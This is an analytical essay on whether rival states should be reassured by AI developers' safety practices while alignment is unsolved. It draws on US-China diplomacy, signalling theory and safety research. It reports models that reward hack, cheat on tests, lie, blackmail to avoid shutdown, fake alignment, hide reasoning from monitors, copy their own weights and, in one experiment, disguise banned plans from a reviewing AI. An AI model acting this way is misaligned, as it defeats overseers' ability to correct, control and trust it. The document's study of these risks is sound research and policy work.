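# Whether evidence of good safety practice reassures rival states while AI alignment is unsolved

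## What a government wants to be reassured about

States that compete over artificial intelligence also have reason to fear each other's accidents. A government may worry that a rival's engineers will lose control of a very capable AI system, and the rival may respond with evidence of good safety practice. Reassuring a state means lowering its estimate of the danger another state poses to it. It is debatable how much such evidence should reassure anyone, because nobody yet has a reliable way to control very capable systems, and even careful engineers can still fail.

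An official who receives a file on a rival state's private AI developers must tell ministers how much less worried their own government should now be. Some of the file is process evidence, which shows how the developers did their work, including the procedures they followed and the reviews they held. Some is outcome evidence, which shows how the system itself behaves, such as test results and incident rates. The file may also include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given use. The official would most like verification, a way of checking the developers' claims that does not depend on trusting them, but may well not get it.

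Washington and Beijing have begun to set up something like this exchange. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce opacity between rivals, with no means of enforcement or verification. Each side will therefore have to judge what it receives largely from the material itself.

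### Developers, alignment and loss of control

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. The leading American ones are private firms, but a foreign government may still see their practices as part of American policy. Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to work cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

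Safety practice is what such a developer does to prevent harm: testing, monitoring, security, written thresholds, incident reporting and, in the extreme case, pausing. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, complained in 2026 that the United States had no federal reporting and disclosure standards for AI safety, which left the industry to "grade its own homework". Much of the evidence that reaches a rival state's officials will be this kind of self-assessment.

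Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching or testing it. That last condition accounts for most of the difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, describes a small experiment that shows why. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned something other than what the researchers meant to teach, but tests with the coin in its original place would not have revealed this.

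Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's effective direction and people cannot readily regain control, but definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to the risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, the European wording would cover a developer being unable to switch off one model for an afternoon, which would fall well short of Bengio and colleagues' definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several more definitions and finds no common one. The official therefore has to check which event the file is about before asking how likely it is.

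The official also has to distinguish loss of control from catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even when control is impossible to regain, the outcomes vary in severity and are not always catastrophic. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe therefore has to include at least how likely the developers are to lose control and how likely catastrophe is if they do.

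### Two meanings of "unsolved"

Bengio and colleagues write that alignment "remains an open scientific problem". They say so in a subordinate clause, as a point readers will accept, before turning to promising research. "Unsolved" in this sense means that no reliable method exists now.

People also use the word for a much stronger claim, that no method can be found before developers build systems whose failure would be catastrophic. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described experts as divided over whether technical safety and governance solutions "can be developed in time". Some people go further and doubt that the most capable systems can be controlled at all. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people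 in every field (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). His remark doesn't prove that control is impossible, but it carries some weight because he is in charge of AI at a frontier developer.

An official who moves from the claim that no alignment method exists today to the stronger claim that none will arrive in time will misjudge the evidence about a rival's safety practice. If a method may still be found, it matters a great deal whether the rival's developers notice warning signs, hold back doubtful systems and put their best people on finding the method, and evidence about their habits bears on all of this. If no method will arrive in time, the one practice that clearly helps is declining to build the system, so the official should look for signs that the developers would stop. The rest of the evidence, however thorough, describes care taken over a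 system that will fail anyway. The stronger claim depends on a forecast of how fast alignment and capabilities research will progress, and experts disagree about that forecast. Some of the experts whose views Bengio and colleagues survey think that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour, or that systems will never acquire the abilities needed to escape control.

### Intention and competence

A state may want reassurance from a rival for two reasons. It may distrust the rival's intentions and fear that the rival will use a powerful system against it. Even perfect control of the rival's systems would not calm this fear. Or the state may doubt the rival's competence and fear that the rival will lose control of a system, causing harm that nobody in the rival's government wanted.

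Diplomats tend to run together undertakings about how AI is used and undertakings that it will stay under control. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is mainly an undertaking about use, and a government can keep it by giving the right orders. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi also told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Taken literally, this second undertaking cannot be fulfilled by giving orders if engineers do not know how to keep AI under control.

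An AI accident in one country could also harm its rivals. The definition Bengio and colleagues give covers systems operating outside *anyone's* control, including that of a foreign government that would like to help. They list autonomous replication, in which a system creates or maintains copies of itself, as a relevant ability. In one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) as its own, and it copied them to new servers. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that models could not yet do this reliably outside the laboratory, because they had trouble with steps such as the identity checks for renting cloud computers. But a system that could pass those checks could spread to other countries, because servers can be rented almost everywhere. Some of the experts they cite think that outcomes as extreme as human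 extinction are plausible, and those would harm every country, wherever the system was developed.

How far a failure spreads depends on where the system was running. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the systems it touches are (energy grids, financial systems, cloud platforms), its access to outside resources and its permission to act. A model confined to one building with few permissions might fail without anyone abroad noticing, but a failure inside a cloud service with foreign customers would be hard to miss. Bessent said that the American and Chinese governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which suggests they accept that some failures will cross the border.

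Goldstein adds a danger that does not fit neatly under either heading, the use of AI by malevolent individuals and groups to make weapons. Here the malice is a third party's, and the receiving state can fault the rival's developers only for safeguards that failed to prevent the misuse. For the official, this is therefore also mostly a matter of competence.

### What a costly signal can show

States have long been able to make their intentions believable through costly signals, which are actions that a sender lacking the claimed quality would find too expensive to imitate. Suppose a government announces that it will fight for a disputed province. A government that cared little for the province might say the same. If the government then mobilises its army at great expense, its announcement becomes more believable, because a government that was bluffing would be less willing to pay for mobilisation.

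Patell and Guest apply this idea to AI. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They call using AI this way "trampling". Their paper concerns harm that a state would do on purpose.

They sort costly signals by when the sender pays and by whether its later conduct changes the bill:

- *Sunk costs* fall at once, whatever the sender does next. The expense of mobilising is one.
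- *Installment costs* fall later, again whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base on an ally's soil.
- *Tying hands* means arranging to pay only if one breaks one's word, for instance by making a public promise that voters and other governments would hold against the leader who broke it.
- *Reducible costs* come up front, and the sender can recover them by behaving as promised. The United States might, for example, house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it trampled anyone.

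The differences matter because an aggressive state also wants to look restrained. Suppose such a state would gain V by exploiting its advantage, and let m be the loss attached to the signal. If m is a sunk cost, the state ends with V − m if it exploits the advantage and −m if it refrains, so it exploits. It also has good reason to accept the loss, since a convincing show of restraint keeps its adversaries from attacking before it is ready. If the state loses m only when it breaks its promise, it ends with V − m if it exploits the advantage and zero if it refrains, so the promise holds once m is at least as large as V. Aggressive and restrained states then send the same signal, so the adversary can't tell which kind it faces and can relax only because exploiting the advantage no longer brings a net gain.

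Two problems make this harder with AI. The first is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A state's conduct today may be poor evidence of how it will act once it is vastly stronger, and a penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a country that AI has made rich. The second is the type shift problem, which is that leaders change, and so do the aims of leaders who stay. Patell and Guest also give a condition for how much of this risk an adversary will tolerate. Let c be the adversary's loss from a preventive war, L its larger loss if it is trampled, and p the probability that a state which is restrained today turns aggressive once it has the power. The adversary's expected loss from waiting is p × L, so it holds back only if p is no greater than c/L. If it thinks being trampled would be twenty times as bad as the war, p must be 5% or less.

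The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Let p be the probability that the rival's developers lose control with catastrophic results, and L the loss to the neighbouring state. The condition is the same, provided that a war would prevent the accident, which is far from obvious. Signals work much less well for accidents because they can reveal only what the sender knows. A government knows whether it cares about a disputed province and can reveal this by mobilising, but it does not know whether it will win. Similarly, a developer may know that it is sincere about safety, and heavy spending on safety may reveal this, but it cannot signal that its methods will work on a system more capable than any it has built, because it does not know whether they will.

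Tying hands works no better against accidents, because a penalty cannot deter an outcome that nobody chooses. It may still deter the haste that leads to accidents.

Mobilising an army shows resolve and also improves the odds of winning. Spending on safety may likewise improve the odds of keeping control of AI. But an observer can judge the odds from the size of an army only with some idea of what victory requires, and for alignment, how effort leads to control is disputed. The spending is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Patell and Guest observe that developers and governments want AI systems to follow their specifications anyway, so self-interest may explain most of the money spent on that problem.

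Promises about intention also depend on competence. The firmest assurance that Patell and Guest consider is a foreclosure guarantee, an arrangement that makes trampling extremely difficult or impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. They concede that making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved technical problem, so a government that offers such a guarantee honestly may still be unable to honour it.

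The official with the file can therefore grant that the rival's developers are sincere and that everything in the file is true. The main question is still how much proof of careful practice should lower the official's estimate of the probability that, within a stated period, those developers will lose control of a system with catastrophic results. On the unsolved-problem view, careful practice hardly changes the risk of catastrophe, because no developer can reliably control very capable systems. On the practice-matters view, careful developers run a much lower risk than careless ones, even without a full solution to alignment.

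## The argument that careful practice says little about catastrophe

Someone who holds the unsolved-problem view can accept everything in the official's file and still say that it should calm nobody. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. *No method.* No developer has a method that reliably controls AI systems far more capable than people.
2. *Probable catastrophe.* Building such a system without such a method would probably end in catastrophe.
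3. *No substitute.* Good procedure does not supply the method.
4. *Conclusion.* Proof of good procedure therefore barely changes the risk of catastrophe.

The fullest defence of the premises comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that turned from technical research towards policy and public communication in 2023. Its staff write mainly to win support for an international halt to AI development, so the numbered version is a reconstruction that uses their reasons for a different purpose. The argument also has to assume that the developers will build the system, since a developer that never builds it cannot lose control of it.

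### Whether anyone has a method

MIRI's *The Problem*, which argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction, starts from the fact that engineers write a learning algorithm rather than writing an AI system's behaviour line by line. The algorithm adjusts the system's weights until its outputs score well. There are hundreds of billions to trillions of these weights, and nobody can set them by hand to give a system a particular goal (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Researchers have learned to identify some of what goes on inside a model. But MIRI quotes Neel Nanda, who led that work at Google DeepMind, calling it "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from such progress that the field has the problem under control.

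MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal for a system, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic difficulty, because training acts on behaviour and many goals can produce the same behaviour. It compares training to natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The agent that kept returning to the coin's old position failed in the same kind of way, on a very small scale.

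Scher and colleagues base their argument on easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developers have tried to prevent. Models still reward hack, meaning they score well in ways nobody intended. Jailbreaks are weaker evidence than they seem, since a model can be easy to trick without having aims of its own. Reward hacking is more relevant because the model departs from its developers' intentions without an outsider tricking it.

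AI developers themselves largely concede that alignment is unsolved. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, meaning one that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Its techniques relied on human supervision, and people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

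Pachocki gives technical reasons. Developers mostly rely on two approaches. The first is to reward a model in training when its behaviour fits a written specification. This works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. The second is to steer the model towards the better-behaved part of what it absorbed from human text. Pachocki thinks this is fragile too, because a model that then trains hard on difficult objectives can learn to bend decent-seeming thoughts to suit the goal. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn into new situations, and he doubts it can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

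Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, have been just as frank. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team for stress-testing alignment, wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*). In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard technique for training models on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, lectured on the same subject in a personal capacity. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. The official *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls alignment an open problem.

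Statements by developers deserve more weight here than MIRI's, since a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to sound confident. They are not wholly disinterested, since Pachocki goes on to ask for safety rules that would also bind OpenAI's competitors, but it is hard to see what Anthropic gains when an employee says it has no plan. Pachocki's claim is also narrower than the premise, because he objects to scaling at full speed and might consider a slower pace responsible. He also reports progress, saying GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a researcher's summary of his impressions, describes a similar trend, in which more capable models have so far been better aligned but the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

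A few researchers reject the premise that alignment is unsolved. Quintin Pope said that alignment "has been basically solved" in a 2023 debate, which Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he expects current strategies to be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. As late as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Garriga-Alonso argues that models now understand them "fairly innately" because developers train them on so much human writing. That removes an old worry, but MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. Pachocki's remark about models bending their thoughts suggests how a model's stated values might differ from its actual ones under pressure.

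Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and is fairly optimistic about it, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. The argument's premise is therefore hard to deny, since no developer has a superhuman system on which to prove its methods. Today's methods may still work on such systems, even though their developers can't yet show it.

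### Whether catastrophe would follow

MIRI argues that the lack of an alignment method would lead to catastrophe. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to keep adjusting its plans towards some target when things go wrong, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks it. A shutdown, a change of goal or a shortage of resources would be an obstacle to almost any target, so a system with the wrong target would tend to resist correction and gather power, even without malice. If it were far more capable than people, it would succeed. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call loss of control the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone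 Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction (quoted by Scher and colleagues).

Other researchers who take the danger seriously are less sure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that power and resources help with almost any goal, but think it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

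Scher and colleagues note that many experts estimate the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. That can be consistent with the premise that catastrophe is probable without an alignment method, because most such estimates include the possibility that a method is found in time. Someone who sees an 80% chance of finding one in time, and a 50% chance of catastrophe otherwise, would also estimate 10%. Dalrymple's figure does contradict the premise, since he assumes no further progress.

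The argument that careful practice is weak evidence about catastrophe depends on the premise that catastrophe is likely without a method for aligning AI. If catastrophe were unlikely even without a method, something else would have to be keeping the risk down, and careful practice might be part of it. Scher and colleagues can argue for a halt without this premise, because they think a 10% chance of extinction would justify one.

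All this concerns systems far more capable than people. The official may worry more about the model the rival's developers will finish next year, which might be only somewhat more capable than today's. MIRI is pessimistic even about gradual progress, mainly because of what it calls the first critical try. It argues that many alignment problems do not appear while systems are too weak to do great harm, so developers will first encounter them when a failure may be fatal.

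In the discussion below MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. If the dragon grows slowly, its owners get more practice while it is small, but they find out whether that practice carries over only once the dragon can burn the city down. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that moving to new conditions is not dangerous in itself. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He said that someone who predicts failure has to say which difference between the conditions will cause it.

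Shlegeris then separated two levels of capability that the dragon story treats as one: the level at which AI systems begin to plot against their developers, and the level at which they become able to overpower everyone. He saw no strong reason why the two should coincide. If plotting starts well before systems can overpower everyone, developers can catch weak systems plotting and test remedies on them. If it starts well after systems have surpassed people, developers will have very capable systems that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. The main danger is that a system starts to plot at about the time it becomes able to succeed.

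Another participant pointed out that AI differs from cars and satellites, which engineers also test under imperfect conditions, because a very capable system may be able to tell whether an opportunity to take over is genuine. Such a system would be like a satellite that ran one program during tests and another after launch. This is a good objection to relying on tests alone, but it has less force against Shlegeris's first case, in which the systems are still too weak to hide what they are doing.

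Yudkowsky also tried to show why even thorough developers would fail. Imagine that two dozen things change between the stage at which failures are survivable and the stage at which they are not. Developers see early signs of twelve, and think of six more and test for them. The other six take them by surprise, and a third of their solutions break. A commenter objected that this assumes every solution is indispensable. The difference is large. Suppose a developer has four safeguards, each with a two-in-three chance of still working:

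- If all four must work, the chance of survival is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%.
- If any one is enough, because a single alarm leads to a shutdown, the chance is 1 − (1/3)⁴, or about 99%.

The 99% figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and a system that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive them all. How close the safeguards come to independence depends on how the developer designed them, which is part of its safety practice.

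Yudkowsky also replied that ours is "just obviously not the society" in which developers search hard for every problem and wait until they have tested solutions to all of them. He doubted that the search would succeed anyway. But if, as this reply implies, part of the danger comes from developers who will not search thoroughly or wait, then it matters whether a particular developer does. Shlegeris himself expected AI companies to be far more reckless than the developers in his example.

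All these replies to MIRI depend on having enough time, and there may be little of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) addresses that possibility. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they warn that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that very powerful systems might permanently escape human control. They also consider the explosion uncertain, because hardware limits or diminishing returns to research could prevent it. If it happened, developers would have little chance to learn from weaker systems, and MIRI's picture of a single critical try would be much closer to the truth.

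A system only somewhat beyond today's could still be very dangerous. Pachocki notes that AI only has to exceed people at enough things, not at everything. Christiano thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government, and possibly succeed, as early as next year. But he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes precautions will improve those odds. This fits poorly with the unsolved-problem view because it allows that care might lower the risk. The claim that catastrophe will probably follow is therefore much weaker for the systems of the next year or so than for superintelligence.

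### Whether good procedure could help

Much of what developers count as good procedure is testing. MIRI argues that no amount of behavioural testing in a toy environment can show that a superintelligence is friendly. Similarly, giving a candidate for high office power in a board game would reveal nothing about whether they would abuse real power. A system that intended to seize control later would have an obvious reason to behave well until then. A developer could therefore run every test, record the results honestly and still not know whether its system is friendly.

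Procedure might instead help by organising the search for a method. MIRI doubts this too. It thinks even a well-funded crash programme would fail to pick out solutions that work, because too few people can recognise one and many have an incentive to oversell their own. OpenAI's experience lends this some support. When the company announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the work 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years. According to MIRI, OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later after a wave of resignations, and Leike, who had led it, accused the company of cutting corners on safety. A foreign official who treated the announcement as proof of good practice would have been relying on a team that was gone within a year. The episode shows that a company can abandon a commitment, but not that the work would have been useless if the company had kept it.

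Barnett and Scher come closest to applying the *No substitute* premise to whole countries. They rate the risk of loss of control as low, middling or high under several possible government responses to advanced AI. They list the centralised ability to implement safeguards as an advantage of a US government project that takes over development, but still rate its risk "High", the same as for private companies under light regulation. They rate only an international halt "Low". Three grades are too few to settle much, since "High" could cover both 40% and 95%. They also expect the US project to lead to an arms race, which could cancel out whatever the safeguards achieve.

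Their preference for a halt exposes a gap in the premise. Good procedure may never give developers a way to align AI, but it may help them recognize that they lack one and stop. Barnett and Scher allow for this when they ask what safety plan would let a project either build aligned AI or "safely notice that its development strategy is too dangerous".

Whether developers notice a problem in time depends partly on how they work. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki explains that OpenAI tries never to train on the content of the reasoning, because a model penalised for incriminating thoughts could learn to hide them. MIRI likewise warns that training methods which reject dangerous thought patterns can drive those thoughts "underground". So even on MIRI's account, a careless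 developer can destroy a warning sign that a careful one would preserve.

Pachocki reports, however, that OpenAI can rely less and less on models' written reasoning as a warning sign, because models mix it with messages and other work that the company does have to supervise, have become better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether developers would detect a misaligned system before it was in charge. They also worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make developers and governments complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led states to assume that deterrence will always work. A developer with a long record of clean tests may be less willing to believe the first bad result.

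MIRI also replies that a cautious project may stop while incautious ones carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If two countries' developers are each building superintelligence, each has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent, then the official faces a 99% chance (1 − 0.1²) of at least one catastrophe. If one country's developers stop, that chance falls only to 90%, even though the risk from those developers has fallen from 90% to zero.

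MIRI cares about both the 99% and the 90%. The official has to estimate the risk from the rival's developers, and proof that they had stopped would be decisive for that estimate. Ministers would need to hear both results, especially because the developers still at work might be their own. *No substitute* is therefore most plausible when applied to the precautions developers take while they continue to build. It is much weaker when applied to habits that would make them stop, although outsiders cannot verify a halt that developers have only promised.

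### No difference, or a difference nobody can see

The conclusion that proof of good procedure barely changes the risk can rest on either the claim that practice makes no difference to the risk or the claim that it does but outsiders cannot detect the difference. MIRI's comparison of training to teaching a tiger not to eat you supports the first claim. The teaching changes what the tiger does without making it care whether you live. If that is right, careful training fails just as careless training does. The example of the candidate playing a board game supports the second claim. The candidate may be honest, perhaps because of a good upbringing, but nobody can tell that from the game.

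Suppose the official thinks the rival's developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If practice makes no difference, both kinds might carry a 60% risk of catastrophe, and the official's estimate stays at 60% whatever the file contains. Now suppose careful developers carry a 20% risk and careless ones 60%, but both can produce the same file. The official's estimate is 40% both before and after reading it. The file is uninformative in both cases, but in the second, finding out which kind of developer the rival has would move the estimate up or down by 20 percentage points, so it would be worth the effort.

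If careful practice makes no difference to the risk of catastrophe, an official assessing a rival state would waste money on further inspections of procedure and should ask instead whether the rival will refrain from building the system. If practice does make a difference but outsiders can't see it, the official should press for better access and better tests. The rival would have good reason to agree if its developers were careful, and they would have good reason to stay careful even while nobody abroad could tell. An official who mistakes a hidden difference for no difference may stop asking for evidence that could have been useful. Officials in the rival state who make the same mistake could conclude that precautions aren't worth taking if they don't reassure anyone.

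Access to a developer's internal information would reassure a rival government much less if the developer couldn't tell whether its system was safe either. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, chiefly to avoid pressure to clean it up and secondarily to make the model harder to copy. The company's own researchers can read the chain of thought, so a government that negotiated access would learn something. But Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. Foreign inspectors who sat beside the engineers during such a test would see the same misleading result. Only better science would help them, and a developer that wants to be careful has to go slowly enough to wait for it.

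## The argument that differences in practice still matter

If good practice does matter, how much careful developers lower the risk depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a scale of possible difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science that has been unsolved for half a century. Care makes the most difference in the middle of the scale, where success is possible but takes great effort. If alignment is trivial, even careless developers will manage it, and if it is like P versus NP, even careful ones will probably fail. Evan Hubinger, who discusses the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thinks alignment could well be about as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could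 come close.

Careful development could lower the risk in four ways. Methods that only partly work may be good enough for systems not far beyond today's. Developers who look for danger may find it and stop. Developers with a lead may use it for safety research. Careful developers may also have fewer of the smaller disasters that also affect other countries.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for much of this in 2023 in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Even partial success with any of the measures he favours would help a little, whereas on the unsolved-problem view almost nothing helps except a working alignment method or a halt to development. He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a family interest in the idea that a careful developer does good. He also thinks the outcome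 will depend partly on luck. In *Success without dignity* he gives humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety research hardly grows. If he is right, some careless developers would avoid causing a takeover despite their carelessness.

### Methods that partly work

Early in 2025, Jan Leike of Anthropic was nervous enough about his company's models to write an internal memo. Developers were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and the resulting models were cheating on coding tests and lying. Anthropic measures alignment mainly by automated auditing, in which one AI puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges how it behaves. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that by this measure the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better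 aligned than those it had released in May. Some extra training data and a few other simple changes almost eliminated one kind of misconduct, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Although Leike calls the measure very imperfect, he says the memo did not age well.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find such fixes themselves. They picked ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small, freely available model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and had about half an hour on one graphics processor to apply it. A separate program then scored the trained model on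 three to five public tests. The agents used the results to try again and could continue for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, or (s − b)/(1 − b), where b is the model's result before training, s is its result afterwards, and 1 is a perfect result. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one test on which it didn't improve the model. They also excluded methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

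For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models nearly always behaved better than the originals in automated audits.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests they didn't much need one for this kind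 of work.

A smaller experiment comes closer to what a frontier developer does. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

For the official, these results are evidence both for and against the view that differences in practice matter. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so a careless developer could afford the same fixes, and the gap between careful and careless developers might shrink. But a developer has to look for a failure and measure it properly before it can fix it. When the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that only wanted a good score could stop there and report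 it truthfully, even though it would show very little about whether the fix works outside that test.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by luck, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts because they had set up a second check for them. Thoroughness therefore seems to matter a good deal for failures that people already know how to measure.

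### Why success may not carry over

Leike and Hubinger both think Anthropic's current models are fairly well aligned, but neither takes this as proof that the same methods will work on much more capable systems. Hubinger, like OpenAI, points out that people can only check whether a fix worked while they can still understand what the system does.

Hubinger worries most about training AI systems on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Gathering money, influence and power helps a system succeed at these tasks, so the training rewards it. Enough of this training might produce a system with lasting goals of its own, which would have reason to pretend to be aligned so that its developers leave those goals alone. If it behaved perfectly in training, further training could not correct those goals. At the start of 2024 Hubinger put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem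 at 20–25%. Almost two years later it was still his main concern, because developers had done little training of this kind and so had not yet encountered the problem.

In 2024 he put the chance that a model would become dangerously misaligned just from learning to predict text at 5–10%. He has since cut that to 1–5%, because developers have scaled up such models a great deal without this happening. So experience with present models can settle some questions about future ones, provided that present models have been exposed to the problem in question.

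Developers hope that AI systems like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment will help with the harder problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that this could lead to "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and people judge it badly in predictable ways. If developers train research agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those the reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent scientists. An official assessing safety research by AI agents would have to take these problems into account.

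Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They studied failures with public tests partly because such tests show whether a fix has worked without relying on anyone's opinion. They did not check whether their improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning. They also expect some failures to appear only after a system has been working for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability. Their results are therefore good evidence that care helps with models like today's, but weak evidence that it would help with superintelligence.

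### Noticing danger and stopping

To stop in time, a developer has to notice that something is wrong and act on it, even when doing so is expensive.

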